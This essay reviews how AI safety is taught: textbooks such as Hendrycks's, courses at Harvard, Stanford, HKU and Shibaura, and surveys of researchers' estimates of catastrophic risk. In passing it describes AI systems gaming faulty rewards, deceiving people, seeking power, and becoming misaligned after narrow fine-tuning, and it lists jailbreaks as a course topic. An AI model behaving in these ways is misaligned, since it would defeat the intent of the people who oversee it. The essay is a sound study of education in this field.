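Since 18 is more than 10, the robot calculates that it does better by leaving Harriet in control. If it were certain that the booking was worth +10, it would gain nothing by asking her, and even a small drawback to asking would be a reason to go ahead without her. The argument depends on Harriet knowing what is good for her and on the robot's estimates being roughly right. A robot that was confident but wrong about her wishes would have as little reason to ask as one with a fixed objective.

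### The case for teaching the mathematics first

There is a good case for the conventional order. The formula for expected loss holds for any L, so a student who learns to minimise a given loss can later minimise a better one. A student will also struggle to see what is wrong with a loss function before understanding what minimising it does. The chess example makes little sense to someone who doesn't know that training favours whichever policy earns the most reward.

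Textbooks also have to stay useful for years. Bishop and Bishop say they focus on ideas "likely to endure the test of time" because the field changes so fast. A chapter on current alignment methods might be out of date within a year or two, while the chapter on probability will still be correct.

These are good reasons to start with the mathematics, but weaker reasons to leave out the choice of objective altogether. Comparing the two chess policies takes only multiplication and addition. The hotel example is ordinary decision theory, and Russell and Norvig teach such problems in their chapter on simple decisions, alongside utility functions and the value of information. That material should stay current as long as the rest of the chapter.

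The framing's effect on what practitioners believe is still conjecture. A student who solves a hundred problems with a given loss might come to think that choosing the objective is someone else's job. Or she might treat the given loss as a simplification for homework, just as physics students ignore air resistance without forgetting that it exists. A lecturer could test this by giving half a class the usual exercises and the other half the same exercises with an added question about what would go wrong if a very capable system minimised the loss.

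### A textbook that begins with catastrophe

Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) reverses the usual order. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the book opens with an overview of catastrophic risks, before the chapter that explains what machine learning is. The overview sorts the risks into four groups:

- Malicious use, such as bioterrorism or using AI to concentrate power.
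- An AI race, in which armies or companies compete and neglect safety.
- Organisational risks, meaning accidents at the organisations that build and run AI.
- Rogue AIs, which pursue a faulty proxy, drift from their original goals, seek power or deceive people.

The faulty chess reward would belong in the last group. Hendrycks calls the problem "proxy gaming" and returns to it in a later chapter. That chapter also has a section on why seeking power can be rational for an AI with some other goal, which is close to the instrumental convergence thesis.

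The chapter on safety engineering is about 60 pages long and has no counterpart in the six standard textbooks. Its methods come from industries that have dealt with dangerous technology for decades. One is to count the nines in a system's reliability. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines and fails once in 100 uses, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three and fails once in 1,000. On this scale, going from 99% to 99.9% is as big an improvement as going from 90% to 99%, though it looks much smaller as a percentage.

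Hendrycks also covers the Swiss cheese model, which treats each safeguard as a slice with holes in it. An accident happens when the holes line up. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous event in ten, and they fail independently, all three will miss only one in 1,000. But if one tired team runs all three, the holes will tend to line up, and the safeguards could miss far more. Hendrycks discusses the limits of such models and the wider causes of accidents, such as organisations that drift into failure. The chapter would give an engineer terms to describe what went wrong at Chernobyl. It also argues that AI developers need a strong safety culture so that they don't put profit ahead of safety.

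Hendrycks gives less space in his textbook to many present harms, including misinformation and privacy breaches, because other authors already cover them well. The book has a section on fairness, but a student who read nothing else would get a lopsided view of AI's harms, much as a student on many ethics courses would. In an endorsement printed at the front, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak calls it the most comprehensive exposition of "the case that AI raises catastrophic risks" and recommends it even to readers who disagree with some of the arguments.

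The book uses few formulas and requires no background in AI, so it could not replace any of the other six in a core course. The publisher recommends it for courses on AI safety, ethics, policy and social effects. Many of the students who read it will therefore have already chosen to study the subject.

There is little evidence of its adoption. The Center for AI Safety has run its own online course based on the book. Bengio and the Cambridge researcher David Krueger endorsed it, but that does not show that they teach from it. The number of university courses that assign it is unknown. A lecturer on a core course could easily use part of it, since the electronic edition is free and Hendrycks wrote the chapters so that readers can choose among them. The pages on safe design, for example, would fit into a single week.

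## What dedicated AI safety courses teach and who takes them

Students who want more than a week on AI risk can take a safety course. A growing number of universities offer one, and student groups and nonprofits run others that carry no credit. The definition of safety varies a lot between courses, so students might spend most of their time on chatbots that make up facts or on how people could lose control of far more capable systems.

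### Harvard's CS 2881

Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who endorsed Hendrycks's textbook, taught Harvard's first AI safety course, CS 2881, in autumn 2025. He also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. He planned from the start to cover many kinds of failure. The examples in *Call for suggestions*, his request for ideas, included malfunction, bias, surveillance, misuse, arms races and loss of control.

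Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) scheduled 13 weekly lectures. Early lectures covered how companies train language models, how attackers get around safeguards, and companies' rules for model behaviour. Later ones covered deception by models, the chance that AI will speed up its own development, the effect on jobs, and military uses. In a post written midway through the term, *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak called the course a "tasting menu" because many of the topics deserved their own course. One week a group exercise overran, and Barak had to move the material on catastrophic risk to a later lecture.

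A total of 274 people filled in a form to express interest in the course. Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) explained that, to get in, applicants then had to reproduce a version of a published result called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Applicants had about two weeks in the summer to complete the task, and Harvard would refund up to $40 of their computing costs. Barak limited places to keep discussion workable and because computing power was scarce.

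The staff chose students by their homework, interest and background, and ended up with a class of 69, a quarter of the number who had filled in the form. (The university's own count is 65.)

Once admitted, students did replication work again for their first project, recreating one of five published results with a small variation, such as using a different model. The final project was a paper of five to ten pages and a poster. Students could extend a replication or attempt something new, and two groups worked on identifying a model from its answers alone. In most weeks, a few volunteers also ran a small experiment and presented it to the class.

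Having students rebuild experiments is a good way to teach a young field, because they learn how fragile the results are. It could also make them more or less worried about AI risk, depending on whether a worrying result holds up.

### What the Harvard students reported

The official course evaluation, which Harvard (2025) compiled in December, is the best record of the students' opinions. Of the 65 students, 44 responded, though many skipped questions. Of the 35 who rated the course overall, 23 called it excellent. The mean rating was 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department. One student described the course as "Fake, but in an interesting way", and several wanted more technical depth and found parts of it speculative.

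In the evaluation, 13 students also answered a question about whether the course had changed their views on AI or AI safety. One now thought safety was "the world's most important problem" and wanted to work on it. Another had learned that alignment and capabilities were closely linked, so even people who study capabilities should follow safety research. A third took some misalignment risks more seriously but still saw AI as "a normal technology" with harms such as scams, cyberattacks and lost jobs. A fourth had never expected AI to take over in the near future and felt the course had confirmed that view. In reply to a different question, a student wrote that they had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI".

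These students attended the same lectures but left with quite different views, so an average shift in concern is a poor summary of a course's effect. Most of the 13 also wrote about understanding the field better, and few indicated how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

More students, 32 in all, answered a question about their plans. Of these, 18 said the course had affected their future studies or job "very much so" or "quite a bit", and only one said not at all. The question covered any effect, so a student who had planned a career in safety and then decided against it would also count as affected.

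The teaching staff sent out their own questionnaire and got 21 replies. Many students felt they had a clearer idea of what safety research includes. Some wanted to do more of it, some had confirmed an interest they already had, and some said their overall position hadn't changed much. The staff used ChatGPT to summarise the replies, and the summary doesn't include the number of students in each group.

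Neither questionnaire can show whether the teaching changed students' views. Nobody recorded those views in September, so students had to judge from memory how much they had changed. Students who responded may also have liked the course more than those who didn't respond (non-response bias).

Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026. The posted lecture notes (Barak, 2026) cover cyberattacks, training methods, self-improving AI, economics and reward hacking (the problem with the faulty chess reward). The students who write the notes introduce themselves at the top, and they include second-year undergraduates and a business student who used to build AI for Meta's smart glasses.

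### From theory to general education

Stanford's CS120 is for undergraduates and requires less research experience. The autumn 2024 version focused mostly on current systems, with lectures on data, robustness, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and validating systems before use (Stanford, 2024). One lecture was titled "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". Future risks also came up, and the last class was on scalable oversight. Students took weekly quizzes, and their final project could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations.

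Princeton has taught AI safety in several seminars. COS 597Q, on technical alignment, admits graduate and undergraduate students. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) compares it with other safety courses. The paper's text describes students writing code to replicate or extend published papers, but its table lists readings, presentations and a final talk, with limited technical practice. Princeton also ran a graduate seminar on technical safety in spring 2025, and an undergraduate course on AI, law and public policy in autumn 2024 that worked like a law school seminar. Law schools have started to offer similar courses. Harvard Law School's *‘We don’t know what the risks are’* (2026) describes one on how law could regulate AI.

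The University of Toronto's graduate course on alignment in early 2024 was much more theoretical. The first half covered idealised models of very powerful AI, such as an agent that always finds the best plan. No such system exists, but students could prove how one would behave and then ask which conclusions still held when they relaxed the assumptions. The second half covered language models, including training on human feedback and scalable oversight.

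Penn's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* is even more mathematical. Its topics include debate between AI systems, ways to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and the off-switch game, a formal version of Russell's hotel-booking example.

At the other end, a general-education course at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) requires no programming. The description of the course, *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the warning that rapid progress in AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". S. D. Goldstein, a philosopher, teaches it in 24 hours of lectures and 12 of tutorials. The first learning outcome is to communicate effectively about catastrophic risks, which a student could achieve without believing the risks are real.

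HKU's reading list includes Russell on alignment, reports of AI models that deceived people in tests, and two papers on catastrophic risk, one co-written by Goldstein. Thorstad's objections aren't on it. The list also covers other worries about AI, with an investigation into biased software used in criminal justice and a critique of the power of large technology companies.

### A seven-week course in Japan

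Tan and colleagues designed a course at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan around present-day AI failures. They define AI safety education as teaching students to recognise common ways that systems fail, plan simple tests for them and propose remedies. They had noticed that Japanese universities often taught AI ethics and general AI literacy but less often had students work out how to test a system.

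The course met for three and a half hours a week and involved no programming. It began with the basics of machine learning, then covered alignment and, briefly, governance. An outside speaker talked about corrigibility, a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down. For the final project, each team picked a risk, identified who it might harm, and planned how to test for it.

In 2024, 35 students enrolled and 19 answered an anonymous survey at the end. Sixteen of the 19 (84%) said they had at least "somewhat" achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. The share for the whole class is probably between 84% and 46%, which is what it would be if none of the 16 students who didn't answer felt they had achieved the goal.

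Students took no test at the start, and the survey recorded how much they thought they had learned, which can differ a lot from what they could do. It also had no questions about catastrophic risk. Tan and colleagues conclude that the design is "feasible and effective", but the survey is much better evidence that it is feasible than that it is effective. The most concrete sign of learning is that one student project later became a peer-reviewed workshop paper.

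### Courses outside degrees

People can also study AI safety without enrolling at a university. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs online groups that discuss readings on either alignment or governance, and provides mentors for their projects. The Center for AI Safety offers a course based on Hendrycks's textbook.

Student groups also run their own programmes. In summer 2026, MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), offered an eight-week reading group on misalignment, technical safety and policy, with no work between meetings (*AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026). Harvard's student group, HAIST, runs similar fellowships. More than a hundred people have applied to its technical fellowship each semester and about half got in, according to the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. The *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* (2026) gives much the same figures for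 the policy programme.

These programmes can reach people whose department has no safety course, as well as practitioners who have already graduated. But people who spend their evenings discussing alignment for several weeks probably already cared about it.

### What each course counts as safety

The table sorts the courses' main topics under four headings. A dash means only that a course's short description doesn't single out the topic. The table also includes a course at the University of California, San Diego. The outline in *Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025) puts "Existential Threats of AI" after jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), deepfakes, and model collapse, in which models get worse after training on other models' output.

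| Course | Present-day reliability | Misuse | Loss of control | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard CS 2881 (2025) | Robustness, emotional reliance | Jailbreaks, surveillance | Deceptive models, self-improving AI | Content policies, regulation |
| Stanford CS120 (2024) | Robustness, fairness, validation | Attacks on models | Scalable oversight | One lecture |
| Princeton COS 597Q | – | – | Technical alignment | – |
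| Toronto (2024) | – | Harmful requests | Idealised agents, scalable oversight | – |
| HKU | Safety engineering, bias | – | Catastrophic risk, alignment | Regulation, institutions |
| Shibaura (2024) | False answers, bias, leaked data | Jailbreaks, hidden instructions | Alignment, corrigibility | Part of one week |
| UC San Diego (2025) | Model collapse | Jailbreaks, deepfakes | Existential threats | – |
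| BlueDot Impact | – | – | Alignment track | Governance track |
| Center for AI Safety | Safety engineering | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | AI races |

Every course includes some material on loss of control, but the amount varies greatly. Toronto spent about half a term on idealised powerful agents. At San Diego, existential threats are one topic in the second of three parts, and the other two cover how generative AI works and how to watermark its output. Graduates of both would answer yes to a survey question about whether they had ever taken a safety course, so their answers would not show how much they had heard about catastrophe.

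### Who enrols

Jay Chooi, who took the Harvard course in 2025, was already helping to run the university's AI safety student group. In the notes on the first lecture, Chooi, Siwek and Wang explain why they enrolled. One of Chooi's reasons was liking Barak's earlier essays on safety. A student like Chooi may well leave the course worried about AI, but the course would have caused little of that worry.

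Entry requirements narrow the group further. Harvard's course page lists proofs, probability, information theory, machine learning and enough Python to train a small neural network. Applicants also had summer homework, which only someone fairly keen would finish without a guaranteed place. The staff considered interest too, so they selected partly for the attitude that a study of teaching effects would measure.

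The students varied in background and in how much they worried about AI. Barak's mid-term post mentions scientists, engineers and law students. One student who recommended the course was "not extremely scared about risks stemming from AI". In the evaluation, 22 students said they took the course as an elective and 14 said it met a departmental requirement. Those 14 may have had other ways to meet the requirement, so they weren't necessarily reluctant to take the course.

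Other courses admit different kinds of students. HKU's requires no technical background, so its students are probably closer to the general student body, though its description begins with catastrophe, which may attract worried students and put off sceptical ones. Shibaura admitted both undergraduate and graduate exchange students. *AI Safety* (2026) at the University of Tübingen in Germany is for master's students in machine learning, computer science or related fields, and prior study of deep learning is helpful.

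Any difference in opinion between these students and those on a core course could therefore be a selection effect, meaning that it existed before the first class. A popular course could avoid this problem fairly easily. If Harvard had more qualified applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, survey both those admitted and those turned away. The result would apply only to people who wanted to take the course, but the two groups should be similar at the start.

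### Demand and supply in 2026

In *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*, Geller (2026) reports that student interest in AI safety is "surging" and that new classes and certificates are appearing across the United States. Recent incidents in which AI agents hacked real systems have added to the demand. Much of this teaching is about protecting AI systems from attack, so a student could complete it without studying alignment.

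Some AI safety training is for people well into their careers. Carnegie Mellon planned a November 2026 launch for a certificate in secure AI aimed at senior and aspiring leaders (Lybrand, 2026, *Information Networking Institute Launches Future of Secure AI Executive Education Certificate*). Training managers matters because they, unlike new graduates, control release dates and budgets.

The number of alignment courses has also grown from almost nothing. When the Toronto course began in early 2024, its lecturer knew of only four earlier regular courses on alignment at major universities, three of them less than six months old. In 2026 alone, courses on safety or alignment were taught at Harvard, Penn, Tübingen and the University of Massachusetts, whose *CS 690S* (2026) covers ways to align AI agents with human values. This list is not exhaustive, but it is close to the worldwide total that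 the Toronto lecturer knew of two years earlier.

Figures for demand are harder to find. Harvard's 274 interest forms are from a single year, the student fellowships' figures are round numbers for past applications, and none of these figures shows a growth rate.

Fortune (2026) reports that US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information sciences at four-year institutions fell by 8.4% in the year to spring 2026, and that graduate enrolment fell by 14% in the year to autumn 2025. Safety courses could therefore attract a larger share of computing students without reaching many more people.

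### Effective altruism and its money

Some critics object to the sources of the field's ideas and funding. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize reducing existential risk. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the movement's ideas are foundational to AI safety, and that an overlapping community spreads them through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. AI safety courses could be another way to recruit people to a worldview.

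A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has invited academics to run their own versions of the Harvard seminar and offered possible help with administrative costs.

An argument isn't wrong because of who paid to spread it, and lecturers can also assign a wider range of reading. On Stanford's course page, the staff told students that white men in rich countries had written much of the recent work on existential risk, and that they had looked for a broader range of authors. The Toronto lecturer used conventional research papers where possible, because many of the founding ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers would find hard to evaluate.

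A balanced reading list addresses disagreements over ideas better than it addresses differences in funding. If a funder will pay for a seminar on alignment and nobody will pay for one on welfare algorithms, students will find more alignment seminars in the course catalogue, even if those seminars assign balanced readings.

### Ties to AI companies

Barak's position at OpenAI benefited students, who heard from people doing the research they were reading about. Of the 11 guests named in the 2025 schedule or in Barak's mid-term post, eight worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The other three came from independent organisations that study AI risk.

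One student thought the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The same student complained of too little open discussion and thought that posting nearly every class on YouTube had discouraged controversy. But 27 of the 29 students who answered said they felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics. Students in a class that mostly agrees will also feel comfortable, so this doesn't show that they heard a strong opposing case.

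Barak disclosed the OpenAI job on the course page and told students where they could complain. Barak also wrote there that it would be a success if graduates went to work on safety for governments, nonprofits or OpenAI's competitors. In the mid-term post, Barak admitted that speakers from OpenAI were easier to get.

Disclosure helps students discount what they hear, but it is no substitute for hearing from a critic. The range of guests seems somewhat wider in 2026. In the first six weeks they included two academic economists, a podcaster and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has since warned publicly about losing control of AI.

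UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) has a smaller tie of the same kind. It acknowledges the AI company Thinking Machines for giving students access to its training tool, and states that sponsors have no influence on content or grades. Universities would struggle to refuse all such help because experiments on large models are expensive.

### Present harms and the case for a broader field

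Another common complaint, that safety courses neglect the harm AI already does, is only partly fair. Stanford's course covered fairness, Harvard's had lectures on jobs and surveillance, and Shibaura's was mostly about present-day failures. The complaint fits Toronto's course better, but the lecturer there thought that present harms and those from more advanced systems need different methods, and that a term is too short for both. On this view, privacy loss, biased decisions and misinformation mostly come from systems doing roughly what people built them to do, while a very general system that could act on its own might cause harm in areas its designers never thought to check.

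Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued for a broader field in *AI safety for everyone* (2025), a year before they measured the gap between ethics and safety research. They think that tying safety too closely to existential risk can drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public a false idea of what the field does, and make people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. They reviewed the literature and found much work on practical problems in current systems, such as robustness and interpretability, and they see this work as a continuation of older safety engineering.

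A course built on this view could attract students who would never sign up for one on human extinction. A sceptic might enrol to learn how to test a medical model and also hear the lecture on oversight. But if "safety" includes everything from false answers to arms races, a lecturer can teach a whole term on safety without reaching the difficult topic of loss of control. HKU, by contrast, put catastrophic risk in the first learning outcome, which makes it hard for a lecturer to skip.

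### Discouraging students

A course on catastrophe could also leave students feeling helpless. If a lecturer presents misaligned AI as inevitable, a student might reasonably decide to study something else. Others might stop listening, particularly if they enjoy building things and can't see where the threat comes from. A lecturer can reduce both problems by explaining how current systems came about, using concrete examples, and spending time on what students could do, including technical work, policy and the arguments for pausing development.

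The limited evidence from Harvard is reassuring, since none of the 13 written answers about changed views expressed despair. One student now found safety research more achievable than they had ever thought. Another still found the subject very speculative but took some "comfort that many people are thinking about it". However, these students had chosen the subject and finished the course, and anyone it had badly discouraged may have dropped out or not answered the questionnaire.

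## What large surveys of AI researchers find

Surveys can show what AI researchers believe about catastrophic risk after their training. They are much weaker evidence of why researchers believe it, because none of the large ones recorded which courses respondents had taken. Their best-known results also seem to contradict each other. In one survey, half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more. In another, only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

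### LEAP's forecasts from mid-2026

The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) new questions several times a year and collected these answers between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. They answered for two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

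| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists both attributed the gap between the columns to faster progress leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever get that large, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

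Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous very capable AI would be and still report different risks. If both accept the median figures and treat the two scenarios as the only possibilities, the one who gives rapid progress a 50% chance would put the overall risk by 2100 at 6%, while the one who gives it a 10% chance would put it at 2.8%. A lecture on how fast AI is improving could close that gap even if it didn't mention alignment.

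The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, compared with 35% for the general public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI that seeks power.

Many of LEAP's experts are not practitioners. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 respondents from August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. If the mix was similar in 2026, computer scientists and industry professionals made up less than half of the respondents, and the overall median could hide a difference between their answers and everyone else's.

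### A panel on 24 risks

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts judged how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be in the next five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a panel of AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries.

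The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophic outcome if organisations carried on as they were. They put the chance at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design. Five risks stayed above 10% even in a scenario with pragmatic safeguards.

These numbers are far higher than LEAP's 1% by 2030, but the bar for "catastrophic" was much lower. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of more than $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. They caution that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the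 severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the results.

The experts gave competition between developers, which can push them to release unsafe systems, the same severity rating as dangerous capabilities (3.49 out of 5). This supports the view that incentives matter more than beliefs.

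### 2,778 researchers in October 2023

The surveys that come closest to covering practitioners are older. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent a survey to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analyse the 2,778 responses in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

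Each respondent answered a question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, and nearly all also answered one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. The table combines figures from the journal version and the preprint of the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
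| The same outcome, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome as in the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human-level AI, if it exists, has extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. Yet its median was twice as high, and the same inconsistency appeared in 2022. Naming a cause apparently makes the outcome easier to imagine. A median of 5% is therefore a rough sign that researchers take the possibility seriously, and shouldn't be read as accurate to within a few points.

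About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Fifty-five percent thought people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Respondents also judged some of the ideas that safety courses teach. They read a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. About 82% thought it likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Respondents were less convinced by instrumental convergence. Taking actions to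 gain power was the only one of eleven possible traits of such systems that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

The share of surveyed AI researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so higher estimates of the danger probably don't explain the growing support.

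AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, described them as "coming soon" in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a defence of the survey's methods posted on 31 October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question and still used the 2023 answers for comparison.

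Grace and colleagues recount mixed results from other surveys done before 2023. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language), and about 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

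### 4,260 researchers in summer 2024

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London distrusted surveys that ask for probabilities, so they designed a different kind. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint website since 2020. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and they analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 71% had a doctorate.

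The researchers surveyed were fairly optimistic. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. But the top three negative effects they picked from a list were the same as the public's: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

The result that drew the most attention came from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories by hand. The table shows the four most common categories, followed by the five closest to existential risk.

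| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Deliberate use of AI to cause harm | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Safety, without further detail | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risk, and they present this as a corrective to the attention it gets from the media and policymakers. But someone who wrote about AI that no one could control might have been counted under "alignment and control" instead. The last five rows add up to 12.0%, though the true share is probably lower because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Many answers did fall into more than one, since the percentages in the full list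 add up to about 137%. If the five categories overlapped completely, the share would be 4.0%, the size of the largest.

Even 12% may be too high. The disempowerment category included people who feared a loss of meaning when machines take over their work, and the sample answer for advanced AI, "I think the most interesting one is AGI", suggests interest more than worry. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) But the figure could also be too low, because none of the five rows covers catastrophic misuse. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a virus was probably counted in the first row, along with people who feared fraud.

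### A probability and a priority

The two surveys' results are compatible because AI Impacts asked for a probability and UCL asked for a single top worry. A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and be certain that it is flooding her country's elections with fake videos. She would answer "5%" in the first survey and "misinformation" in the second.

When respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated eleven scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. A powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked seventh. If respondents had been asked to name only one worry, probably few would have chosen extinction.

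Allowing only one answer also makes every concern look rare. By the same measure that gives 3% for existential risk, only 4.5% of AI researchers prioritise bias and 4.0% privacy, which does not mean that the field dismisses either. The UCL result does not put an upper limit on how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, since a respondent who wrote about jobs might give extinction a 1% or a 20% chance.

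The difference matters for education. A course could raise a student's estimate of the risk from 1% to 5% without changing her greatest worry, and an evaluation that used only the UCL question would show no effect.

### Framing and funding

The AI Impacts survey has drawn strong criticism, much of it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume human-level AI would exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions on extinction did not specify how it would happen.

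Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the last row of the AI Impacts table but not to the first three, which had similar medians without that assumption. Van Erven's complaint is fair, but fixing it might not lower the estimates, because the wording that specified a mechanism, loss of control, produced the highest median.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and question whether researchers should be forecasting at all. They think that treating researchers as experts with special knowledge of the future hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and that respondents contradict themselves when the wording changes. But she points out that every policy on AI depends on somebody's guess about the future, and that the results at least disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

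A more awkward problem is that people who write 5% may not mean it. In a study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her result, since someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. No one seems to have tested AI researchers with such examples, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

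Another common objection concerns the 2023 survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has had support from several backers of effective altruism. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the funding went to paying respondents to make the sample less biased. This is a reasonable defence of the answers, but a less convincing defence of the choice of questions, which a funder's interests could influence without anyone behaving badly. A group that worried mostly about surveillance would have written a different survey, as the UCL team did.

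### Who replied

Most people invited to each survey did not take part. UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, even if they gave up. The 4,260 responses it analysed are 4.3% of the people invited. AI Impacts reports 15%, excluding emails that bounced. For comparison, the table shows responses to both surveys as a share of all invitations sent.

| | AI Impacts (2023) | UCL (2024) |
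|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts got a higher response rate than UCL largely because it paid respondents. After a trial in which paid invitations got many more replies than unpaid ones, it offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, while UCL offered nothing. Grace also criticises UCL for leaving out a fifth of its completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only the surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box.

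A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme example of how large that difference can be. It describes a survey of people who had chosen to attend a talk on AI existential risk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer to a lightly adapted version of the AI Impacts question was in the 40–60% range.

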